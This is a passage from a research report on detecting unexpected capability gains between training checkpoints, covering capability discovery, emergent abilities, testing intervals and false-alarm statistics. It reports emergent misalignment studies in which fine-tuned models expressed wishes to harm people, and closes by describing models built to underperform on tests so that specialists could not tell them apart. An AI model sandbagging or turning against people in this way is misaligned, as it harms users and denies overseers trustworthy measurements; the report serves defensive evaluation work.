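CapTrack also has the model always choose its most likely next token, so repeated attempts give nearly the same answer. This makes comparisons steadier but can't reveal a task that the model solves only once in a hundred tries. A canary battery needs to sample answers with some randomness to measure Pass@N. It also needs different tests, because CapTrack includes BoolQ, which the Olmo developers dropped, and has no test of hacking ability.

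### Abilities nobody thought to test

A fixed battery can detect only the abilities that someone thought to test for. Grey and Segerie argue more broadly that a test can confirm that a model has an ability but can never prove that it lacks one. Adding more tests helps, but the number of possible skill combinations grows much faster than any list of tests.

Sampling questions from many subjects is a partial answer. SuperGPQA covers 285 graduate subjects, so a developer could draw new questions from it at each checkpoint and give them to both the checkpoint and the starting model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that general knowledge tests can catch jumps in capability that specialised tests miss. But exam questions would be unlikely to reveal an unexpected gain in the ability to persuade people.

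A model can also invent the tests. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) call the model that invents tasks the "scientist" and the one it tests the "subject". In each round, the scientist reads a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new kind of task, with instructions and a way to grade the answers. It adjusts the difficulty to suit the subject and discards ideas too close to existing ones. The subject then attempts the task, and the result goes into an archive.

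With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, at a cost of about $0.10 per task. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The search found strengths and weaknesses that would be hard to guess. For instance, GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in sequence.

A developer could build an archive of tasks with the starting model and rerun them at every checkpoint. Lu and colleagues did something similar when they tested the weaker Llama 3 8B on the tasks developed for GPT-4o. The developer should also run a new search at some checkpoints, because an improved model may be able to do tasks that the first search didn't cover. The developer would then have to test the starting model on any newly solved tasks, because it might have been able to do them all along.

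About 20% of the scientist's proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds, so the search had not exhausted the possible tasks. The results also depended on which model acted as the scientist. Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced 2,873 tasks in 46 groups, including more unusual ones such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. Lu and colleagues recommend using the method in addition to existing safety tests.

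For a canary battery, the most serious limitation is that every task was text that the subject answered in a single reply. Such a search would probably have missed much of the improvement in Claude Mythos Preview, which was clearest when the model could run programs and work through an attack over many steps. The automated grader was also less reliable on very difficult tasks.

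## How suddenly can an ability appear between two checkpoints?

A model can fail a narrow task almost every time at one checkpoint and do it reliably at the next. Scores on broad benchmarks usually change over hundreds of training steps, which leaves time for a battery of canary tasks to detect the change. Some apparent jumps come from scoring that gives no credit for partial success, and developers can avoid these by scoring each part of a task. Other jumps remain even with smoother measures, and frequent testing makes catching them early more likely but not certain.

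### The emergent-abilities debate

The debate about sudden abilities began with comparisons between models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

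Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring was part of the explanation. On six of the tasks, they measured the probability that models assigned to the right answer and found that it rose with model size, even among small models whose scores were flat.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from how answers were scored. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules that mark an answer entirely right or entirely wrong. When they instead counted the wrong tokens in GPT-3's arithmetic answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also added more test problems and found that even the small models occasionally succeeded.

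Their argument rests on simple arithmetic. If a task needs L correct steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, its chance of completing the task is p^L, assuming the steps are independent. For a ten-step task:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

If a task requires ten correct steps and errors are independent, raising accuracy per step from 0.80 to 0.95 lifts task success from about 11% to about 60%. Suppose accuracy per step starts at 0.50 and rises by 0.05 between checkpoints until it reaches 0.95. A battery that counts only completed tasks would show a rise of less than three points over the first four intervals and 49 points over the last three. A battery that scores each step would show a five-point rise in every interval.

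But averaging the steps can hide a jump if one step is much harder than the rest. Suppose a model gets nine steps right 95% of the time and the tenth only 5% of the time, so it completes the task 3% of the time. If the tenth step improves to 95%, task success rises to 60%, but average accuracy per step rises only from 86% to 95%. Evaluators should therefore report each step of a canary task separately, especially the one that experts consider the bottleneck.

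### What later work found

Some jumps remain even with better scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested pretraining checkpoints and found that MMLU scores improved sharply once the training loss fell below a certain level. The probability that the models gave to the correct answer showed the same turning point, even though it can rise gradually when accuracy can't.

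A smooth score can also measure the wrong thing. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724. The error is small when measured by the number of wrong tokens, but the answer is off by 7,000.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, proposed an explanation that fits both sides. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, varying only the random seed at each size. The seed sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its data. At some sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that could add numbers longer than those in training and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but training only one model at each size could make the ability appear to jump suddenly. The two groups remained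 distinct under a continuous measure of error.

Zhao and colleagues saw a similar split when they reset the last layers of a Qwen model 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture containing 10% MMLU-style questions. One group of the retrained models scored near zero on MMLU, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Much of the difference came from whether a model had learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, which practice on the test format can teach.

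Comparisons of many models tend to look smoother. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis of two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, in which none of 12 benchmarks showed a sharp transition. The evidence suggests that the way abilities are scored produces many of the apparent jumps but not all of them, and that averaging over many runs can hide the real ones. A developer watches only one run at a time, and an ability that grew slowly in an earlier run may appear suddenly in the next, even with the same data.

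### Jumps within one training run

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how quickly individual models change during training, which comparing finished models of different sizes can't show. It uses Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints, and tests ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. After the first steps of pretraining, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, up to step 143,000.

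One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct next number stayed very low, then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. The timing of this jump varied widely between runs, but larger models learned the task earlier on average, and some of the smallest never learned it.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention, which a model uses to draw on earlier parts of the text. When they copied the attention patterns of 16 components from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, the earlier one gained most of the missing ability. Even the probability of the right answer gave little warning of the jump, so scoring with partial credit would not have helped here.

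These were very small skills, each tested with a single prompt. The score on a benchmark with hundreds of questions may still rise smoothly if a model learns the required skills at different times. Performance on a dangerous task that depends on one missing skill would be more likely to jump.

The longest delays occur in grokking, in which a small network fits its training examples, shows little progress on new ones for a long time, and then learns to solve them. The delay is hard to predict. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), only one of five runs at a particular learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) grokked within 100,000 steps. A different formula for the network's artificial neurons changed the delay by a factor of 2.6 to 3.5.

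Researchers also use the word "grokking" for sudden progress in reinforcement learning. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs for a robot-sorting game in a programming language they had invented. Before this training, the model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only complete solutions did not improve the model, because it never produced one.

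Sun and colleagues began by rewarding programs for each check they passed. This partial score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, while the model still solved almost no problems completely. They switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the problems, and then its success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100%. It was clear early on from the partial score that the model was learning something, but not when it would succeed.

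*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theory of why this happens. When the next level of difficulty is much harder than the last, nearly all the rewards at that level come from lucky guesses, from which the model learns little. Once the model starts producing sound solutions, training reinforces them and its success rate rises quickly. The theory predicts longer plateaus when the training problems have large gaps in difficulty.

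A model's failed answers may show earlier signs of an ability. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) found that a model was unusually uncertain about which tokens to write near the start of its answers to problems it would later solve. A developer could record this uncertainty during testing with little extra effort, but the finding concerns problems in the training set and may not hold for canary tasks.

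None of these reinforcement-learning jumps occurred outside the training domain, where the published curves are mostly gradual. In Hu and colleagues' 100-step series, the average off-domain score changed by less than two points over the whole run. The fastest broad gain was a 24-point rise in MATH-500 scores, which Yang and colleagues got by training on logic problems. Their settings imply a run of about 290 steps, so the score rose by an average of eight points per 100 steps, and faster at the start. Even if much of the gain was only better presentation, a battery has to flag it before anyone knows the cause.

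### How quickly emergent misalignment sets in

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case of narrow training with a wide effect. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and its answers to unrelated questions began to express a wish to harm people. The training changed the model's tendencies rather than its abilities, since it could presumably have written such answers before. The case can still show how quickly a side effect may spread.

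Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps, saving a checkpoint every few steps. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. Only two of the 12 became misaligned with both random seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters.

In the runs that became misaligned, the last checkpoint without a statistically significant change ranged from step 8 to step 36. DeepSeek-V3.1 hardly changed until step 8 and then deteriorated sharply. Qwen3-235B showed no significant change through step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Tests every 100 steps would have missed the onset in all of these runs.

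By the last safe checkpoint, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average, so a developer could often have stopped in time. But when Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after the models had learned an average of only 38.6% of the task. The medical data overlapped more with the test questions than the coding data did, since many of the questions concerned harm and safety. Side effects may therefore appear earlier when they are closer to the training data.

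Other studies disagree about how abrupt the change is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Harmful answers spiked soon after the risky advice began, but no consistent change in the model's parameters marked the onset. The model also appeared to recover after only 40 safe examples, but this effect largely disappeared once they made the safe and risky answers equally long.

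By contrast, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually increased steadily as the training loss fell, following a logarithmic curve. Both descriptions can be accurate, because if the loss drops quickly at the start of training, a side effect that follows it smoothly will still appear within a few steps.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained models on bad answers to one kind of request, such as for advice or a summary, in medicine, finance or sport. Misalignment spread more strongly to the same kind of request in another subject than to a different kind of request in the same subject. If abilities spread in a similar way, which nobody has shown, a battery should vary the kind of request as well as the subject.

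### How far apart can the tests be?

A developer can work out the longest safe interval between tests from the fastest growth seen in earlier runs. Let A be the score that triggers an alert and D the higher score at which the ability would be dangerous. If the score rises by at most g points per training step, it takes at least (D − A)/g steps to rise from A to D.

In the worst case, the score crosses the alert threshold just after a test, so the developer loses a full interval before the next one. Training may then continue for T steps while the results come in. To leave a lead time of L steps, the interval between tests must satisfy:

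interval ≤ (D − A)/g − T − L

Suppose the alert threshold is 20%, the dangerous level is 50%, and the fastest growth is 10 points per 100 steps, slightly above the average in Yang and colleagues' logic run. The score then takes at least 300 steps to rise from the threshold to the dangerous level. If results take 50 steps to arrive and the developer wants 150 steps of warning, it must test at least every 100 steps.

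If growth is twice as fast, the score crosses the gap in 150 steps and no testing interval is short enough. The developer could lower the alert threshold, which would cause more false alarms, or pause training at each test until the results arrive. Pausing automatically after an alarm would also reduce the number of training steps needed as lead time, because the ability can't grow while training is stopped. If T and L were both zero, testing every 150 steps would be enough.

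The rule fails when a score really does jump. If a score climbed steadily from zero to 100% in 20 steps, it would go from 20% to 50% in six, so the developer would need to test every six steps even with automatic pauses. The rule also assumes that earlier runs included the fastest possible growth, which is doubtful because results differ between random seeds. A developer should use several earlier runs and leave a generous margin, whatever interval company policy requires.

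Frequent testing takes less compute than it sounds, at least for reinforcement learning, because training already requires so many answers. In the runs by Cheng and colleagues, the model generated 8,192 answers per step. If these averaged 4,000 tokens, each step produced about 33 million tokens. The example battery for a model learning to code uses 47 million tokens, about as many as 1.4 training steps. Running it every 100 steps would add about 1.4% to the tokens the model generates, and running it every 10 steps would add about 14%.

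### Frequent probes, with a full test on alarm

A cheaper plan is to run a small part of the battery often and the whole battery less often. For the coding example, a probe could include the test of finding flaws in short programs, one attempt at each of the planted flaws, and the two controls for obscure facts and refusals. That comes to 4.6 million tokens, about a tenth of the full battery. Over a 1,000-step run, at $2 per million tokens:

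| Plan | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full battery every 100 steps | 470 million | $940 |
| Full battery every 100 steps, plus a probe every 10 | 930 million | $1,860 |
| Full battery every 10 steps | 4.7 billion | $9,400 |

These figures leave out the computers that run the simulated networks, which would make the last plan more expensive still.

The developer could also measure how much probability the model gives to a written solution, which doesn't require the model to generate new answers. This might reveal progress while the success rate is still zero, as it did for Wei and colleagues' small models. But in Baherwani and colleagues' experiments the probability jumped along with the ability, so this measure is better used alongside the probe than in place of it.

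If a probe raises an alarm, the developer should pause training and run the full battery on that checkpoint, then a dangerous-capability evaluation if the battery confirms the gain. A sudden gain in an ability that the probes don't cover would still go unnoticed until the next full battery, up to 100 steps later.

A developer who saves checkpoints more often than they test them can find out afterwards when the gain began. Baherwani and colleagues did this by testing a checkpoint halfway through the run, then one halfway through whichever part had to contain the change, and so on. With 154 checkpoints, this takes about eight tests. This search works only if the model keeps an ability once it has gained it. For a score that goes up and down, like HumanEval in Hu and colleagues' longer run, the developer would have to test every saved checkpoint around the alarm.

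## How large must a change in score be before it counts as a gain?

On a 200-item test with a starting score of 30%, chance will rarely raise the score by more than about 8 points in a single comparison. But a battery makes hundreds of comparisons, and some will show larger rises by chance. To keep false alarms rare, the developer has to ignore rises below about 16 points, or about 10 if they compare the model's answers item by item. Finding smaller gains takes much larger tests or evidence from several checkpoints.

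Suppose a model's score on a 200-item security test rises from 12% to 19% during mathematics training. If the model's ability had not changed, a rise that large would happen about 3% of the time. But if the developer ran 20 such tests at the same checkpoint, at least one would show a rise this large by chance about 40% of the time.

### Luck in the questions and the answers

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool that the developer could have used. A different draw would have given a different score. If a model solves a share p of n items, the standard error, which is the typical size of this kind of mistake, is:

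√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 30% on 200 items, that is 3.2 points.

The standard error formula assumes that the items are unrelated. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and Miller found that its true standard error was about three times what the formula gives. The formula would also understate the error for ten canary items about the same program, or for a test like Anthropic's Firefox trial, where nearly all the successes relied on two flaws. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that compares two models' scores while accounting for groups of related items.

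The second kind of luck comes from sampling, since a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The developer can reduce this noise by asking for K answers to each item and averaging them. The variance of the score (the square of its standard error) is then:

(V + W/K)/n

V measures how much the model's chance of success differs between items, and W is the average variance of its answers to a single item. Taking more answers per item reduces only W's contribution to the score's variance. In Miller's example with 198 questions, taking ten answers to each instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

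Sampling more answers to each question is often more useful than adding questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared a very large number of model pairs and found that sampling usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. For two training runs tested on SWE-bench Verified, the noise from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the noise from sampling.

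Miller advises against saving computation by making the model always pick its most likely token. The model may then always solve an item it had a 60% chance of solving and always fail one it had a 40% chance of solving, so scores differ more from item to item. This setting also doesn't make results fully repeatable. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran an unchanged Llama model twice with the same command, and 1.3% of its roughly 25,000 answers switched between right and wrong. Different hardware or software raised that to as much as 2.8%. The answers change because computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total.

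In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measured how fine-tuning changed models' tendencies and found that an unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between servers. A developer should therefore rerun the starting model alongside each checkpoint, on the same machines, instead of relying on a score from weeks earlier.

### The same training with different seeds

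The random seed also affects how far the effects of training spread to other tasks. In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K for 87 steps. They were comparing ways to correct a mismatch in which the software that generates answers and the software that updates the model assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. They used three seeds for each method and tested the trained models on five off-domain benchmarks.

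The table shows three of the methods, with the average score and the standard deviation across seeds. "CIS" is the team's new correction.

| Benchmark | Items | Before training | No correction | Exact correction | CIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, science and mathematics subjects | 3,153 | 48.0% | 50.0% ± 0.4 | 50.5% ± 2.2 | 51.9% ± 0.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,172 | 72.6% | 72.9% ± 0.7 | 67.5% ± 5.7 | 72.9% ± 1.3 |
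| OpenBookQA (school science) | 500 | 66.6% | 69.7% ± 0.4 | 69.2% ± 2.1 | 72.1% ± 1.8 |
| HumanEval (code) | 164 | 44.5% | 48.4% ± 1.9 | 50.0% ± 1.2 | 53.3% ± 2.5 |
| MBPP (code) | 500 | 33.4% | 33.7% ± 1.4 | 33.3% ± 1.2 | 35.8% ± 2.4 |

Across all the methods, the spread between seeds ranged from about 0.2 to 6.3 points. A larger test would not have narrowed it much. Every model answered the same questions and always picked its most likely token, so the spread reflects real differences between these models. On ARC-Challenge, the choice of questions contributes a standard error of about 1.3 points, far less than the 5.7-point spread with exact correction.

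Whether the spread between seeds counts as noise depends on what the developer wants to know. A checkpoint that has become better at hacking is more dangerous even if two other seeds would have produced a harmless model, so the alarm doesn't have to allow for variation between seeds. The expected range, however, has to allow for it, because that range comes from earlier runs with other seeds. Those runs also have to use the same training method, because with identical data, HumanEval scores rose by about 4 points without correction and about 9 with CIS.

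Three seeds are too few to measure the spread well. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the measured one. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), another three-seed experiment, had AI agents try to improve Qwen3-4B-Base and found standard deviations mostly between 1 and 3 points, with a maximum of 6.9 in code.

Most studies of transfer don't measure how much scores vary between training runs. Hu and colleagues decided which changes were significant with a Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which combines evidence from several benchmarks. The test accounts for chance variation in test results but not for differences between training runs, and their main comparison used only one model per subject. The 1.81-point off-domain loss they found after mathematics training is therefore good evidence about that model but weaker evidence about mathematics training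 in general.

### Movement between neighbouring checkpoints

Scores also fluctuate during a run. *Signal and Noise* reports that a 1-billion-parameter model's score on ARC-Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points during its last 30 checkpoints. Benchmarks that fluctuated more also tended to vary more between seeds and to give less accurate forecasts of a larger model's scores. A developer who can do only one run can therefore use the fluctuation within it as a rough guide to which canary tasks are unreliable. This evidence comes from pretraining, however, and scores may behave differently during reinforcement learning.

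Averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints removes much of the fluctuation. Wang compared two training runs on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. With one checkpoint from each, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, which is borderline. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, averaging delays detection, because a sudden gain at the latest checkpoint raises the five-checkpoint average by only a fifth of that gain.

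A smooth upward curve can also be misleading. Wang notes that every point on it usually comes from the same questions, so the curve shows the noise from sampling but not from the choice of questions. A model may be improving steadily at those 200 questions without improving at the skill they represent.

### Two hundred chances of a false alarm

Suppose a battery has 20 probes of 200 items each, the developer runs it at 10 checkpoints, and the model starts at 30% on every probe. To compare each checkpoint with the starting model, the developer needs the standard error of the difference between two scores:

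√(2p(1 − p)/n) = √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7/200) = 4.6 points

If the developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in each comparison, the alarm level is 1.645 standard errors, or 7.5 points. With 20 × 10 = 200 comparisons, the developer should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms if training changes nothing.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole run to 5%, each comparison may have a risk of only 0.05/200 = 0.025%. That puts the alarm level at 3.48 standard errors:

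3.48 × 4.6 = 16 points

A true gain of exactly 16 points would trigger the alarm only about half the time, because luck is as likely to lower the measured score as to raise it. For an 80% chance of detection, usually called 80% power, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher:

(3.48 + 0.84) × 4.6 = 20 points

The model would have to go from solving 30% of the items to 50%. Extending the run later to 20 checkpoints would double the number of comparisons, so the developer should fix that number in advance or keep some of the 5% in reserve.

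### Comparing answers item by item

The calculation above wastes information because it ignores that the starting model and the checkpoint answer the same items. Most of their results will agree, and McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the items on which they differ. Kübler and colleagues adapted the test to detect whether compressing a model had made it worse, and a developer can use the same test to detect whether training has made a model better.

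If ability hasn't changed, an item that switches is as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, like a coin toss. Suppose 30 of the 200 items (15%) switch, 25 to right and 5 to wrong, so the score rises by 10 points. The chance of at least 25 heads in 30 tosses is 0.016%, below the corrected limit of 0.025%, so the alarm goes off. If 24 switch to right and 6 to wrong, the chance is 0.07%, and the alarm doesn't go off.

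For planning, an approximate formula is more convenient. If f is the share of items that switch, the standard error of the change is:

√(f/n) = √(0.15/200) = 2.7 points

The alarm level drops to about 9.5 points, and the gain needed for 80% power to about 12. The assumption that 15% of items switch may be too low for sampled answers. Wang's rule of thumb puts this share, f, at roughly p(1 − p), which is 21% here.

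| Method | Alarm level | True gain needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison, separate scores | 7.5 points | 11.4 points |
| 200 comparisons, separate scores | 16 points | 20 points |
| 200 comparisons, paired, 15% of items switch | 9.5 points | 12 points |
| 200 comparisons, paired, 21% of items switch | 11 points | 14 points |

To catch a smaller gain, the developer can rearrange the formula to find the number of items. For a gain of δ = 5 points, with 15% of items switching:

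n = (3.48 + 0.84)² × f/δ² = 18.7 × 0.15/0.05² ≈ 1,100 items per probe

Twenty such probes would need about 22,000 answers at each checkpoint, more than twice as many as the example battery for a coding model needs. Without pairing, each probe would need about 3,100 items.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping questions whose result never changes between runs. They ran a model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The result was the same every time for 5,604 questions, and leaving those out kept most of the useful evidence. This is sensible for detecting losses but a bad idea for a canary battery, because a new ability would show up on the questions that the starting model always fails.

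The number of switched answers does not by itself show whether a model's ability has changed. In the same study, two compressed versions of a Llama model changed about 9% of their answers. One scored 0.8 points lower, a clearly significant drop across 25,000 questions, while the other did not get worse.

A capability may have changed even if its probe stays below the alarm level. Kaplan recommends reporting how large a change could have gone undetected. If a 200-item probe shows a paired rise of 2 points, the true gain could be as large as 2 + 1.645 × 2.7 ≈ 6.5 points.

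Kaplan also describes a simple way to check the whole procedure, by comparing two sets of answers from the same model. Across 40 model versions, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points on one group of questions. The difference was statistically significant for 2 of the 40 versions, the number expected at a 5% error rate. A developer can run this check before training starts. If the battery raises many more false alarms than planned, something in the calculation is wrong.

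### When several probes rise together

The Bonferroni correction treats one false alarm as a failure, however many real gains the battery finds. False-discovery control instead limits the expected share of alarms that are false. In the usual version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the developer calculates a p-value for each probe, meaning the chance of seeing a rise at least that large if ability hadn't changed. They sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one, in position i, that satisfies:

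p-value ≤ (i/m) × q

They then flag that probe and every probe before it. If q is 5%, on average no more than 5% of the flagged gains should be false, provided the probes' scores are independent or tend to rise and fall together.

Suppose the five smallest of 20 p-values at one checkpoint are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007, 0.009 and 0.012, and the rest are large. At a 5% false discovery rate, the Benjamini-Hochberg limits for the first five positions are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125, so the developer flags all five. Bonferroni would flag only the first. Benjamini-Hochberg suits narrow training, which often moves several scores at once, but it is less helpful for detecting a dangerous ability that shows up on a single probe.

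Kübler and colleagues compared ways of combining benchmarks into a single decision. Pooling all items worked best when a change affected every task, and using the task with the largest standardised change worked best when only one task was affected. A canary battery needs the second approach at least as much as the first. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found clear shifts in two of seven tendencies while the overall score did not change.

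### Adding up small rises

A gain of 5 points would usually stay below the alarm level at every checkpoint, but it would keep appearing. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 and factories use for quality control, adds up such small deviations. At each checkpoint, the developer measures how far the score is above its expected value, in standard errors, and calls this z. The running sum S then changes as follows:

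new S = max(0, old S + z − k)

The allowance k stops ordinary noise from building up, and the maximum stops a run of low scores from hiding a later rise. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit h.

With a paired standard error of 2.7 points, a steady 5-point rise gives z = 1.8. If k is 0.5, the sum grows by about 1.3 per checkpoint, reaching 1.3, 2.7, 4.0 and 5.3. With h set to 5, the alarm goes off at the fourth checkpoint, although no score came near the 9.5-point level for a single test. If tests are 100 steps apart, the alarm comes 300 steps after the gain first appeared. Because of this delay, a developer should also keep the single-test alarm to catch sudden jumps.

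SAS, which makes statistical software, lists three main ways to choose h and k. One uses the average number of tests before an alarm, which should be high when nothing has changed and low when something has. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes monitoring deployed models this way and describes the same trade-off between false alarms and delay. With k = 0.5, h = 5 and independent errors, a false alarm would occur about once in 900 tests.

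The errors in a canary battery aren't independent. If the starting model scored too low on a probe by chance, every later checkpoint will look better than it is. In the worst case, the same error recurs at all ten checkpoints, and an error of just over one standard error pushes the sum past 5 by the end. That would happen on about 16% of probes. Sampling many answers from the starting model reduces the problem, and applying the chart to earlier runs that had no real gains would show how much of it remains.

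Alarm settings also need testing on each model. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes alarm rules developed on GPT-4o-mini to detect when a conversation drifts. Applied unchanged to two other models, the CUSUM rule detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations in one and 1 of 18 in the other. A simpler threshold rule detected 11 and 16, but also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift.

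### What to compare the score with

The starting model is the best baseline for deciding whether the checkpoint is more dangerous than before, but comparing their scores doesn't show why a score rose. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) reviewed how the makers of released reasoning models measured off-domain gains on multiple-choice tests. The makers nearly always had the model write an answer and then extracted it with software, so better formatting could account for part of a reported gain.

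To measure how much of a change comes from training in general, the developer can train another copy of the starting model, as a control, for the same number of steps on unrelated data. Kaplan did something similar with Qwen3.5-9B, training one copy on harmful medical advice and a control on correct advice about the same questions. The original model refused 87% of harmful requests, the control refused 79%, and the copy trained on harmful advice refused 62%. Harmful advice seems to have lowered the refusal rate by 25 points compared with the original, but by only 16 compared with the control. The test had only 35 questions, so the 8-point gap between the original and the control could be due to chance.

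Comparing a model with a control run subtracts any gain that both kinds of training produce, including dangerous ones. If mathematics training and the control both raise a hacking score by 10 points, the difference is zero, even though the model is 10 points better at hacking than before. Developers can therefore use a control to help explain an alarm, but should never use it to dismiss one. A control run also doubles the cost of training, or more than doubles it if the developer wants several seeds.

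A forecast is the only baseline that directly defines an unexpected gain. It can come from earlier runs or from a curve that relates scores to computing power, but its error makes the alarm less sensitive. If forecasts are typically off by 3 points, the combined standard error is √(2.7² + 3²) ≈ 4 points, and the corrected alarm level rises from 9.5 points to about 14. A gain that the developer predicted correctly can be just as harmful as a surprise, so the developer also needs a fixed alert threshold that applies whatever the forecast was.

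### Why most alarms will be false

Even a well-designed battery will produce mostly false alarms if real gains are rare. Suppose 1 training run in 50 produces a dangerous gain, the battery catches 80% of those, and it raises a false alarm in 5% of the other runs. In 1,000 runs:

- 20 have a real gain, and the battery catches 16 of them.
- 980 have no real gain, and the battery raises a false alarm in 49 of them.

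Only 16 of the 65 alarms are real, or about 1 in 4. In general, if r is the share of runs with a real gain, s the sensitivity and a the false-alarm rate per run, the share of alarms that are real is:

sr/(sr + a(1 − r))

Nobody knows the value of r. If it were 1 in 10, about two-thirds of alarms would be real, and if it were 1 in 500, about 3% would be. The 5% rate holds only if the developer has corrected for all 200 comparisons. Without the correction, nearly every run would raise an alarm, so an alarm would carry almost no information.

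The alarm is still useful for narrowing the search. The developer would have to investigate only 65 runs in 1,000, and a run without an alarm would have a 0.4% chance of containing a dangerous gain, down from 2%. Whether this is practical depends on how easily the second test can separate the 16 real gains from the 49 false alarms.

For nine out of ten confirmed alarms to be real, a second test that keeps 95% of real gains can let through only about 3% of false alarms. This limit is easier to meet because the developer now makes one comparison instead of 200. If answers are paired and 15% of items switch, about 130 items are enough to detect a 12-point gain, and about 750 are enough to detect a 5-point gain.

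The items used to check an alarm have to be new, and both the starting model and the checkpoint have to answer them. Reusing the original items would repeat the luck that set off the alarm. The first estimate of the change will also usually be too high, because the developer chose that probe for its unusual score. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the tendencies chosen for further study shifted by about 18 points. On newly written questions, the clearer of the two shifts, in self-interested behaviour, was 12 points.

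Testing on new items removes only the false alarms caused by luck. A model will also score higher on new items if it finishes more of its answers, refuses less often or has practised similar problems. These false alarms may be much more common than the 5% in the calculation. If they occur in one harmless run out of five, only about 1 alarm in 16 would be real. The second stage therefore also has to include longer token limits for the starting model, a separate count of refusals and equal practice for both models before anyone treats the rise as a new ability.

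## Could a model hide the gain?

A model can become better at something and still score no higher on the canary tasks. The cause is usually mundane, such as a poorly suited prompt, but researchers have also built models that fail tests they could pass. Specialists could not reliably tell these models from normal ones. The best remedy so far is to train a copy of the model briefly on a correct answer and test it again. This often brings out the ability, but it doesn't show why the ability didn't appear in the first test.

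### Three reasons for a low score

The most ordinary reason a canary battery would miss a gain is poor elicitation, where the prompt, tools or token limit fail to bring out what the model can do. Canary batteries are prone to this because they have to be quick and keep the same prompts for the whole run, while training changes how the model writes. When Li and colleagues changed only the prompt template, their puzzle-trained model failed nearly every MATH-500 problem, so a battery with the wrong template would have missed its mathematical ability.

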